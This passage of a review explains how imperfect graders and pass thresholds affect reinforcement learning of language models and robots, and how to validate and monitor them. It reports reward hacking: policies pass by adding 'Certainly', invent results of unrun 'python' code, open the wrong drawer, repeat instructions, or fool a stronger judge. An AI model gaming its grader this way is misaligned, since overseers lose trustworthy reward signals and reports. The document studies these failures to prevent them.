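| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matched the prediction. The policy still improved when the grader failed 70% of correct programs, and it learned almost nothing when J was zero. At a J of −0.1, the policy collapsed surprisingly fast for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy wrote longer responses, which got no reward when they exceeded the length limit, so the real J may have been lower than −0.1.

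The experiment provides weaker evidence about "fate", because the noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training ended, and 1,410 steps were too few to show whether they would catch up. It also didn't penalise drift from the original model, although many training runs do. Under the same theory, this penalty makes the policy settle at a point that depends on J, so a worse grader leads to a worse policy however long it trains.

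The two runs with a J of 0.3 are the most relevant to choosing a threshold, because they compare false positives, which a lenient threshold increases, with false negatives, which a strict one increases. False positives did more harm, by 1.4 percentage points. Rad and colleagues link this to their prediction of how fast errors disappear late in training, but by that prediction the run without false negatives should have done better, and it did worse.

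A better explanation is that passes were much rarer in the run with false negatives, so GRPO gave each one a larger advantage. At the starting success rate of 12.8%, J / σ is 1.56 for that run and 0.68 for the run with false positives. Small groups remove most of this difference. If every problem were equally hard, about 73% of groups in the run with false negatives would contain no pass at all, and the average gap between good and bad outputs would be 0.75, compared with 0.60 for the run with false positives. These values are still in the right order, but this explanation means that the extra harm from false positives may depend on how often the policy succeeds. A policy that already solved most problems might show the reverse.

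### Equal error rates, different damage

Random errors can affect outputs independently or several at once. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared four patterns of random error. They trained models on short Python problems with three tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward. During training, they flipped test results with a probability of 10%, either separately or in blocks. The table shows the average reward on 90 validation problems at the end of training, calculated from the correct test results and multiplied by 100.

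| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing flips | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Every result in the group | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All the results of one program | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| Nothing: each result flips separately | 85.2 | 86.4 |

Flipping a whole group lowered scores by almost nothing, while flipping programs or single results separately lowered them by 2 to 5 points. Most of these figures come from only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In a larger set of runs with Qwen3 8B, flipping 20% of whole groups lowered scores by less than a point, and flipping 30% lowered them by about 2. The 95% interval at 20% ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

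Flipping every grade in a group does relatively little harm because it exactly reverses every advantage. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average push on the policy is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the correct one, and the comparisons within each group are either all correct or all reversed. Flipping grades separately scrambles the order of the programs instead.

Plesner and colleagues also show that two graders with identical error rates can produce different training signals. Suppose a grader has a 10% chance of turning all of a group's passes into fails and, independently, a 10% chance of turning all its fails into passes. Then 81% of groups keep the right comparisons, 1% have them reversed, and 18% end up with all rewards equal. The average push is again 0.8 times the correct one, but here the reduction comes mostly from lost comparisons and only slightly from reversed ones.

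Noise around a threshold affects each output separately, so it probably resembles the more harmful error patterns. By contrast, a grader that is too harsh on a whole prompt lowers every score in the group, which can fail outputs just above the threshold but can't rank a worse output above a better one.

### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

Random pass/fail flips don't depend on what the policy writes, so the policy can't learn to cause them. But real graders often make the same mistake whenever an output has a certain property. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of these repeated mistakes.

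Their policies solved sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. The experimenters added a rule that made the checker wrong in a particular way, and trained for 500 steps with DAPO, the variant of GRPO that discards groups with identical rewards. They observed four patterns:

- *Ideal*: the policy improves as it would with a perfect grader.
- *Delayed*: it improves more slowly but ends up at about the same level.
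- *Plateau*: it improves and then stops well short of that level.
- *Collapse*: it gets worse, sometimes until it solves almost nothing.

The table shows how often a single attempt at a new problem was correct.

| The checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
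| Fails correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen3-1.7B lost about 3 points when its grader passed half of all wrong answers at random. Its performance collapsed when the grader instead passed only the wrong answers that contained "python", which were a small share of the total. Judged by error rates measured before training, the second grader would have looked better than the first.

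Before any training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 53.3% of problems when sampled less randomly, so a policy that plateaus at 64% has learned fairly little arithmetic.

False negatives that followed a pattern did little harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker marked every answer written in English as wrong. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums, though later than usual.

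The two trigger words had different effects because the policy picked up a different habit with each. It put "Certainly" at the start of an answer and worked out the sum as before. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every answer passed, and the policy had nothing left to learn from. With "python", the policy wrote a short program, didn't run it, and made up the result.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with a phrase's *conditional advantage*: the average advantage that outputs containing the phrase would get from a perfect grader. They then trained a separate OLMo3-7B policy for each of about 60 three-word phrases, passing any answer that contained the phrase. These four show the range of results:

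| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that accompany good work spread with it, and training levels off once they appear throughout the policy's responses. A phrase that accompanies bad work is harmful if it is common at the start, but if it is rare, the policy tends to drop it before it earns much reward. This happened with "Let me verify", and that policy ended close to the roughly 0.9 reached with a perfect grader. With "reason step by", the policy learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering.

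Some grading errors are hard for a policy to trigger even when they follow a clear pattern. When the checker passed wrong answers of a certain length, most policies couldn't hit that length reliably, and fewer than 30% of their wrong answers passed. They did better when that length was about 300 tokens, close to what they usually wrote.

The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned a false pass only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it and learned almost normally. At 80%, training was much slower, but it no longer collapsed. A biased score near a threshold works more like these partial triggers than like a guaranteed pass. In the illustration, the surface feature raises the chance of passing to 66% for an output of quality 0.68. The policy would probably learn to improve its outputs rather than use a feature that spoiled them, but a harmless feature could still spread.

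### What happens when near misses pass

The rule that passes answers within 10% of the correct one most resembles an error at a cutoff among these tests, because it depends on how far the answer is from being right. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer was a near miss that passed, so the answers in almost every group got equal rewards. One would expect the same plateau from a threshold that is too lenient.

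Narrowing the band of accepted answers barely helped. Qwen3-1.7B scored 66.9% when the grader passed anything within 100% of the correct answer, and 69.2% when it passed only answers within 10%. The policy only has to get its answers inside the band, and the band's width hardly matters after that.

Egashira and colleagues also cut the band in half, so that near misses passed only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo3-7B. This is probably because a policy with imperfect arithmetic is most likely to pass if it aims for the middle of the passing range, and a one-sided band moves that middle away from the correct answer.

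A threshold on a quality score shouldn't push the policy towards a wrong target in this way. It has no upper edge, so the policy is safest aiming well above the cutoff. But if the score can rise for reasons other than quality, the policy can get its margin above the cutoff from those instead.

Rewarding near misses did more harm when the starting model was more capable. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, collapsed with every band except one that allowed an error of 0.01%. It could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not train it to improve.

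### Bad outputs that score like good ones

An output that is far from good can still score almost as high as a good one. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with Robometer, the robot reward model that had no false positives at a threshold of 0.6 when a robot moved a bowl. In another task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but it sometimes opened the upper one. Robometer gave these wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes. The average for all attempts was 0.32 because most failures achieved very little.

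The robot was trained with several rewards. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| True completion of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's probability of success | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's progress score, stopping above a probability of 0.6 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
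| RoboReward, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |

With every learned reward, the robot became better at the task but also more likely to do the wrong task. A developer who watched only the success rate would have thought training was going well. In related runs on this task, the 0.6 threshold passed 89% of wrong-drawer attempts and 73% of successes, so its J was negative for that kind of failure.

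Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula that describes training with a penalty for drifting from the original policy. When the reward has only a weak influence, a kind of output becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average for the outputs it competes with, even if good outputs score higher. Wrong-drawer attempts scored far above the usual failures, so they replaced some of those failures.

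They tested the rule on a second task, in which the robot had to put a particular cube on a block. From attempts made before training, they predicted that Robometer would reinforce stacking the wrong cube in one arrangement but not in two others. In the first arrangement, the robot's rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, it fell to zero.

The same rule partly explains the triggers that worked only half the time. With a pass/fail reward, an output's average reward is its chance of passing. A trigger that passes half the time earns more than an untrained policy that is right 20% of the time, but less than a policy that is right 85% of the time. The trigger should therefore spread briefly and then die out, which would fit the slight delay that Egashira and colleagues observed.

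This suggests looking most closely at the outputs that score just above the threshold. Some score there because they are nearly good. Others are a kind of failure that the grader can't distinguish from success, and moving the threshold slightly won't separate them.

### Why some studies find noise harmless

Two papers reach nearly opposite conclusions about noise in math training. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that a policy could learn well from very noisy rewards. In the figures Gupta and Joshi give, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise.

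Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that real checkers repeat the same mistakes, often because the reference answer is wrong, rather than flipping verdicts at random. Some earlier work had trained models on supposedly wrong answers with little drop in performance, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16.4% of those answers were correct. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest, which were wrong answers the model itself had given. Its MATH-500 score was 9 points lower than when it was trained on correct answers, and no better than when the reward only checked the format.

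Damage grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. Real mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the conflict by asking whether the policy can learn to cause the error. Randomly flipped grades mostly slow learning. If the policy can produce an exploitable error often enough for training to reinforce it, performance plateaus or collapses. Wrong reference answers fall between these cases because each one rewards a specific wrong answer to a single question. The policy can't apply that answer elsewhere, so accuracy falls gradually as the share of wrong references rises.

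The survey also describes a case where naturally occurring errors stayed harmless. Incomplete tests for short Python problems inflated the training reward by about 8 points but made almost no difference to accuracy on new problems, and the number of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps. Errors by language-model judges have done more harm. In one run, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock phrase, which the judge accepted as correct. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

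Some disagreements come more from the training setup than from the grading errors. One study in the survey found that randomly flipping rewards lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. It trained for a fixed number of passes, penalised drift from the original model, and left out the usual limit on update size. Under those conditions, slower learning permanently lowers performance. The choice of model also matters. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only a delay.

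This explanation seems right in outline, but much of the evidence for it comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. The model may have seen the test problems before, since it could complete more than half of them from their opening words. Results on that test may therefore make a noisy grader look more useful than it is. The theory is also incomplete, as Gupta and Joshi acknowledge, because nobody has extended the analysis of random errors to errors a policy can exploit.

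### The missing experiment

None of these experiments directly shows what happens when a grader is reliable far from its threshold and unreliable close to it. They flip verdicts at random, or according to a word, a format or a wrong reference. The bands of accepted answers around a correct sum do depend on distance, but they pass every near miss, whereas a noisy score passes only some near misses and also fails some outputs that should pass. The claim that a policy has the most incentive to use a surface feature just below the threshold is therefore inferred from arithmetic.

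No published experiment appears to have measured whether a noisy grader makes outputs bunch just above a threshold. The box-drawing network trained at an overlap of 0.5 tended to stop not far above that value, but its grader was exact, so this result doesn't show whether a policy would use a grader's errors to get there.

Box drawing would be a good task for the missing experiment, because a program can calculate the true overlap. Experimenters could add random noise to the overlap before applying the threshold, along with a small bonus for some irrelevant property, such as an even width. If the illustration is right, the property should spread fastest when most boxes are just short of passing. In a comparison run, they could flip the same share of verdicts regardless of overlap, to test whether errors do more damage when they are concentrated near the cutoff.

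## How can a threshold be validated and kept stable?

To validate a pass threshold, a developer checks that outputs scoring above it usually meet the intended standard and that outputs scoring below it usually don't. A threshold can pass this check before training and fail it later if the grader changes or the policy starts writing different outputs. Exam boards have methods for checking a cut score and keeping it steady when the test changes. These methods transfer fairly well to a changing grader but less well to a changing policy.

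### Three kinds of evidence

*Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores* (Kane, 1994) argues that a passing score rests on two assumptions. The first is that people who score above it are likely to meet the performance standard and people who score below it are unlikely to. The second is that the standard is reasonable for the decision. Kane proposed testing these assumptions with evidence about the procedure for setting the score, the internal consistency of the results, and their agreement with outside criteria. Cizek and colleagues list specific checks of each kind, and most have a counterpart for a grader.

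| Evidence | For an exam | For a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | How the board chose and trained the panel, and whether panellists judged independently | Who labelled the outputs, from what description, and with which version of the grader |
| Internal consistency | Whether a repeat would give the same cut, and candidates the same result | Whether another sample would give the same threshold, and outputs the same verdict |
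| Outside criteria | Whether results fit other tests and course grades | Whether passing outputs also pass fresh expert review or stricter tests |

Evidence about how a threshold was chosen is the easiest kind to collect and the weakest. PAKT does not explain its threshold of 0.85. That value may have been right for its robot, but without an explanation nobody could use the same procedure to choose a threshold for a new task.

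Outside criteria are more informative, though they can be wrong too. Cizek and colleagues imagine a state reading test that rates 72% of pupils as proficient, while a national test with similar content rates only 39% that way. One of the two standards is probably unsuitable, but the comparison doesn't show which. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that a larger test suite rejected. When someone inspected such programs, only about half were wrong. A disagreement between two graders is therefore a reason to read some outputs before changing the threshold.

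### The standard error of a threshold

A different panel of equally good experts would have set a slightly different cut score. The *standard error* estimates how much the cut would vary from panel to panel. For n panellists whose individual cuts have a standard deviation of s, it is

standard error = s / √n

If ten panellists' cuts have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of their average is 6 / √10, or about 1.9 points. Another ten panellists could easily produce an average cut 4 points higher or lower. Halving the standard error would take forty panellists.

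The formula assumes that panellists judge independently. *Estimating the Standard Error of the Judging in a modified-Angoff Standards Setting* (MacCann and Stanley, 2004) therefore applies it to the first round of judgements, and notes that it can't account for the discussion in later rounds. The Korean doctors' small final standard error is thus probably an underestimate.

A grader's threshold usually comes from a sample of outputs that experts have labelled, so the sample is another source of error. A *bootstrap* estimates it in three steps:

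1. Draw outputs at random from the labelled sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original.
2. Calculate the threshold from the new sample in exactly the same way as before.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the 1,000 thresholds is the standard error.

In the earlier worked example, good outputs averaged 0.75, bad ones averaged 0.55, and the threshold with the fewest errors was 0.69. If experts had labelled 200 outputs and the developer had fitted a bell curve to each class, the threshold's standard error would be about 0.011, and 95% of the bootstrap thresholds would fall between roughly 0.67 and 0.71. With 50 labels, the range would be about 0.65 to 0.74. That range covers nearly every threshold the example considered, from the one with the highest J to the one chosen by weighting false positives three times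 as heavily as false negatives.

The draws should usually take whole prompts, with all their outputs, because outputs to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 among eight outputs to the same prompt. With that correlation, 200 outputs from 25 prompts provide about as much information on the checker's failure rate as 42 outputs from 42 prompts.

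The bootstrap also treats the experts' labels as correct. If the experts were far too lenient, all 1,000 thresholds would be too low, and the standard error would still be small. Only a second group of experts could reveal the problem, as happened when two panels of dental teachers set pass marks 16 points apart.

### Would the same output pass twice?

*Decision consistency* is the probability that two independent gradings of the same output give the same verdict. If an output passes with probability p, the two gradings agree when both pass it or both fail it. Lee (2005), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy Under the Compound Multinomial Model*, gives the general formula, which for pass and fail comes to

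consistency = p² + (1 − p)²

In the earlier example of a noisy grader, the threshold was 0.7 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. An output of quality 0.72 had a 0.66 chance of passing. Its consistency is

0.66² + 0.34² = 0.44 + 0.12 ≈ 0.55

The output therefore gets the same verdict twice only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *Decision accuracy*, the probability of the correct verdict, is 0.66 for this output because the correct verdict is a pass.

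Accuracy and consistency are much higher when averaged over many outputs. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the same grader gives the right verdict 96% of the time and the same verdict twice 94% of the time. But if training moves the policy's outputs into the range from 0.6 to 0.8, accuracy falls to about 80% and consistency to 73%, even though the grader is just as precise. A consistency figure measured at the start of training may therefore be too high for the rest of the run.

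Exam boards can rarely make candidates sit the same exam twice. Livingston and Lewis (1995), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Test Scores*, showed how to estimate the consistency and accuracy of pass/fail decisions from a single sitting, usually to within a percentage point. A developer doesn't need their method, because an automated grader can grade everything again. However, a second grading with the same instructions is a weaker test than a second exam with new questions. Rewording the rubric before the second grading would make it more like a second exam.

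High agreement can also be nearly meaningless when one verdict is rare. Suppose a grader passes 5% of outputs and gives the same verdict twice 92% of the time. Two graders that each passed 5% at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the grader achieves:

kappa = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

Only one in five outputs that pass the first grading would pass the second. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance. Caban picked the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the share in the whole field may differ. Kappa suits two fixed graders that both judge every output. Krippendorff's alpha is better if some verdicts are missing or the number of graders varies.

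### Why regrading doesn't correct a grader

Averaging several gradings reduces random noise but leaves any bias in place. For example, suppose an output with a true quality of 0.72 should pass and one with a true quality of 0.68 should fail, but the grader wrongly gives the second output 0.04 extra because it ends with a confident sentence. The grader's scores for both outputs then vary around 0.72, so they have the same chance of passing however many gradings are averaged.

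| Gradings averaged | Chance that each output passes | Same verdict twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 55% |
| 9 | 88% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 96% |

Regrading makes the verdict on the good output more accurate and the verdict on the bad one more consistently wrong. The consistency figures are the same for both, so they can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Decision accuracy, as exam boards usually estimate it, has the same limitation. Lee's method defines a candidate's "true" score as the average over endless repetitions of the test, which includes any constant bias.

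The essay-grading audit *LLM Judges as Raters* found that random variation between gradings by the same judge accounted for 7.8% of the variance in ENEM essay scores. Differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 16.7%, and disagreements between judges about particular essays for another 14.3%. Regrading reduces only the random variation. At least 38% of that variation came from a sampling setting that a developer can turn down, and for one judge all of it did.

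Using several judges helps more if they make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. They broadly agreed on ten of the answers. The other five came from a question whose grading rules didn't cover answers that reached the correct conclusion but left out the decisive statute. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 marks out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Most of the models graded like the first two examiners, and none consistently graded like the third.

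Fifteen answers are too few to show how often this happens, and the third examiner wasn't necessarily right. But a developer who saw only the models' scores would have thought the matter was settled. Since a pass takes roughly half marks, the choice of reading could decide whether such an answer passes. Whoever writes the rubric should make that choice explicitly.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

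*LLM Judges as Raters* is the most thorough application of exam boards' methods to automated graders so far. Twelve language models from four companies scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM and 1,400 English school essays from the ASAP collection, scoring each essay three times. One model became unavailable partway through and scored only the Portuguese essays. The audit took about 110,000 model calls and cost around $460.

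The judges' average severity differed by up to 219 points on ENEM's scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored essays 30 points higher on average than the human reference, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points lower. A bootstrap over essays put the spread between 212 and 226 points. The reference scores came from websites that mark practice essays, so the true zero point for severity is uncertain, but this doesn't affect the differences between judges.

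People normally choose a judge by how well its scores correlate with human scores. By that measure the twelve judges were almost the same, with correlations from 0.47 to 0.56. Correlation doesn't change when a judge raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so it can't be used to detect severity.

On the English essays, the two trained human raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the score range, while the eleven model judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%. This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because eleven raters tend to have a wider range than two. Measured by standard deviation, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters.

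The judges' severity also depended on the rubric's wording. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order from lenient to harsh, but rewording the English one changed the order considerably. A correction measured with one rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

New versions of the same model were often much harsher or more lenient than the old ones:

| Change of version | Shift in average score |
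|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were too large to be due to chance. The models ran on a commercial platform, so part of each shift could come from the platform's software rather than the models.

A uniform shift in scores would not affect GRPO if the raw score were the reward, but it can change which outputs pass a fixed threshold. The 133-point drop was about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores. If a policy's scores had the same spread and half its outputs passed before the update, only about 23% would pass afterwards, even though the outputs were no worse.

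### Putting two graders on one scale

When this year's exam is harder than last year's, exam boards use *equating* to place scores from both exams on one scale. One common design includes a set of identical questions, called *anchors*, in both exams. When a grader changes, the anchors are a fixed set of outputs that both the old and new graders score.

Let c be the old threshold, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of each grader's scores on the anchors. *Mean equating* moves the threshold by the difference between the means:

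new threshold = c + (m_new − m_old)

*Linear equating* also allows for a difference in spread:

new threshold = m_new + (s_new / s_old) × (c − m_old)

Suppose the old threshold is 0.70. The old grader's anchor scores have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the new grader's have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Mean equating gives a new threshold of 0.63, and linear equating gives 0.61. A third method, *equipercentile equating*, sets the new threshold so that the same share of anchors falls below it as fell below 0.70 under the old grader.

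Matching a new grader to an old one needs no expert labels, but it carries over any mistake in the old threshold. Matching a grader to the experts' standard requires experts to score the anchors too. The audit tested this second method, which it calls calibration, with 100 anchor essays. The error column gives the typical distance from the human score, averaged over all the judges. The last two columns are for the earlier example, in which Nova Lite was the judge and the pass mark was 600.

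| Calibration | Typical error | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 points | 56% of all essays | 1% |
| Mean | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

A few anchors were enough for most of the improvement. With mean calibration, the typical error was 167 points with 10 anchors and 162 with 30. Equipercentile calibration reduced the typical error least, probably because it estimates the whole score distribution from 100 essays.

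Equating doesn't change the order in which a grader ranks outputs, so it can't correct errors caused by a poor ranking. To fix those, the developer needs a better grader.

A correction that is right on average can also be wrong at the threshold. Some judges in the audit gave weak essays too much credit and strong ones too little, though this varied between sets of essays and was reversed on one set of English essays. For a training run, the correction mainly has to be right near the threshold, so it makes sense to choose many of the anchors from there. The audit didn't test anchors chosen this way.

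### Monitoring the grader

The simplest way to keep a grader stable is to run a fixed copy of it on one's own computers, with the same instructions and settings throughout. The owner of a commercial grader may change or withdraw it, so a developer who uses one can grade the anchors again at intervals and compare the results with stored scores, since the old version may no longer be available.

With m anchors, the standard error of the average change is the standard deviation of the individual changes divided by √m. In the audit, that standard deviation was between 47 and 104 points, so 20 essays gave a standard error of roughly 11 to 23 points. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of tests. Detecting the 19-point change in Claude Opus required about 100 essays.

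The number of anchors should depend on the smallest shift that would matter. If many outputs score close to the threshold, even a small shift can change a lot of verdicts. To check this, the developer could regrade a recent batch of outputs with the threshold a few hundredths higher and lower and count how many verdicts change.

Monitoring agreement with human scores also worked, but less well. With 20 essays, it detected the largest change 77% of the time. It also doesn't show whether the grader has become harsher or more lenient, which the developer needs to know to correct the threshold.

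### When the policy changes

Anchors don't change, so they can't show when a threshold no longer suits the policy's current outputs. The grader may score all of them as before while making new kinds of mistakes on outputs that nobody had seen when the experts labelled the sample.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how a grader's errors depend on the model that wrote the answers. They had 15 language models solve problems and then judge each other's solutions without seeing the correct answers. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by a fairly weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its J on that model's solutions would be only 0.17.

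Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, so the wrong solution looks right. The judges also made more mistakes on hard problems, where they often rejected correct solutions. They tended to compare each solution with an answer they had worked out themselves, which was often wrong on hard problems.

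Both results are worrying because a policy becomes stronger during training and starts to solve harder problems. But Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than one model at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi consider it a hypothesis that the same happens to graders with a reference answer, which can at least compare the final result with that answer.

The survey contains some evidence from training runs. When a weak judge graded medical answers against a rubric, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. In another run, which used the policy's own majority answer as the reference, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

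Precision is a poor guide to this problem because it can rise while the grader gets worse. Suppose the grader always passes 90% of correct answers. At first, 30% of the policy's answers are correct and the grader passes 32% of the wrong ones, as Qwen2.5-72B did with the weaker model. Later, 80% are correct and the grader passes 83% of the wrong ones. Precision rises from 0.55 to 0.81 because there are fewer wrong answers left to pass, but J falls from 0.58 to 0.07, so the grader can hardly tell correct answers from wrong ones.

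Experts should label fresh outputs during training, using the same written description as before and without seeing the scores. They should also relabel a few old outputs to check whether they have become stricter or more lenient. If J has hardly changed but the best threshold has moved, the developer can move the threshold, but this won't help if J has fallen sharply at every threshold.

Small samples can reveal only large changes. With 50 good outputs and 50 bad ones, a J of 0.68 has a standard error of about 0.07, so comparing two such samples would reliably reveal only a drop of 0.2 or more. Reading outputs that pass takes less work and can reveal a new kind of false positive. If 50 randomly chosen passes are all good, the share of bad outputs among all passes is probably below 6%.

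### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their graders well enough for anyone to reproduce the errors. They recommend reporting:

- the grader's identity, version and settings, and separately those of the grader used for the final evaluation
- its false positive and false negative rates, or J with a margin of error, on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training
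- whether the errors are random or follow a pattern, and how a model-based grader responds to deliberate attempts to fool it
- a trusted measure of success alongside the training reward
- results for the final and best saved versions of the policy, and the variation between runs
- results for more than one family of models, on problems published after the models' training data, with random rewards as a comparison
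- how carefully someone checked the reference answers

The list doesn't mention thresholds. For a grader that produces scores, it should include the threshold, how the developer chose it, its standard error, and any changes during training. Histograms of scores from the start and end of training would show how many outputs were so close to the threshold that a small error could change whether they passed.

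### A sequence of checks

Training experiments have tested some of the following steps, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

Before training:

1. Write down what a barely acceptable output looks like, and fix the grader's version, instructions and settings. Exam boards do the equivalent, but no training experiment has isolated the benefit.
2. Have experts label outputs from the current policy, set the threshold, and bootstrap it. Sharony and colleagues' replay experiment partly supports this step, though their threshold didn't determine the reward.
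3. Try to fool the grader with empty answers, stock phrases and confident nonsense. In one training experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers retrained a judge on the tricks they had found. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the policies collapsed. A new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.
4. Choose a set of anchor outputs, many of them near the threshold, and store the grader's scores. The audit tested anchors on essays, but nobody seems to have used them in a training run.

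During training:

5. Grade the anchors again at regular intervals and after any change of software. If the scores have shifted, equate the threshold. This is also untested in training.
6. Label a fresh sample of outputs and recalculate J and the best threshold. No experiment has reset a threshold in this way, but some have used estimated error rates to correct the policy's updates. In one, a second checker reviewed about 10% of the answers that the main checker had rejected. When the main checker's mistakes depended on formatting, the correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2.
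7. Compare the training reward with a more trusted grader's verdicts, and pause if they diverge. Using the trusted grader for only some of the training is a limited remedy. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, a perfect checker on every tenth step turned plateaus into delays. Preventing collapse took a perfect checker on every second step, and the policy still kept producing the trigger.

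After training:

8. Test the policy against the original standard with a grader that played no part in training, and have experts read some of the outputs. A second model isn't enough by itself. In one experiment in the survey, a policy trained with one judge also learned to fool the stronger judge that the researchers had used as their reference.
9. Measure the grader's errors on the final policy's outputs, and publish them with the threshold and the labelled sample. This comes too late to help the finished run, but it gives the next one a better starting point.
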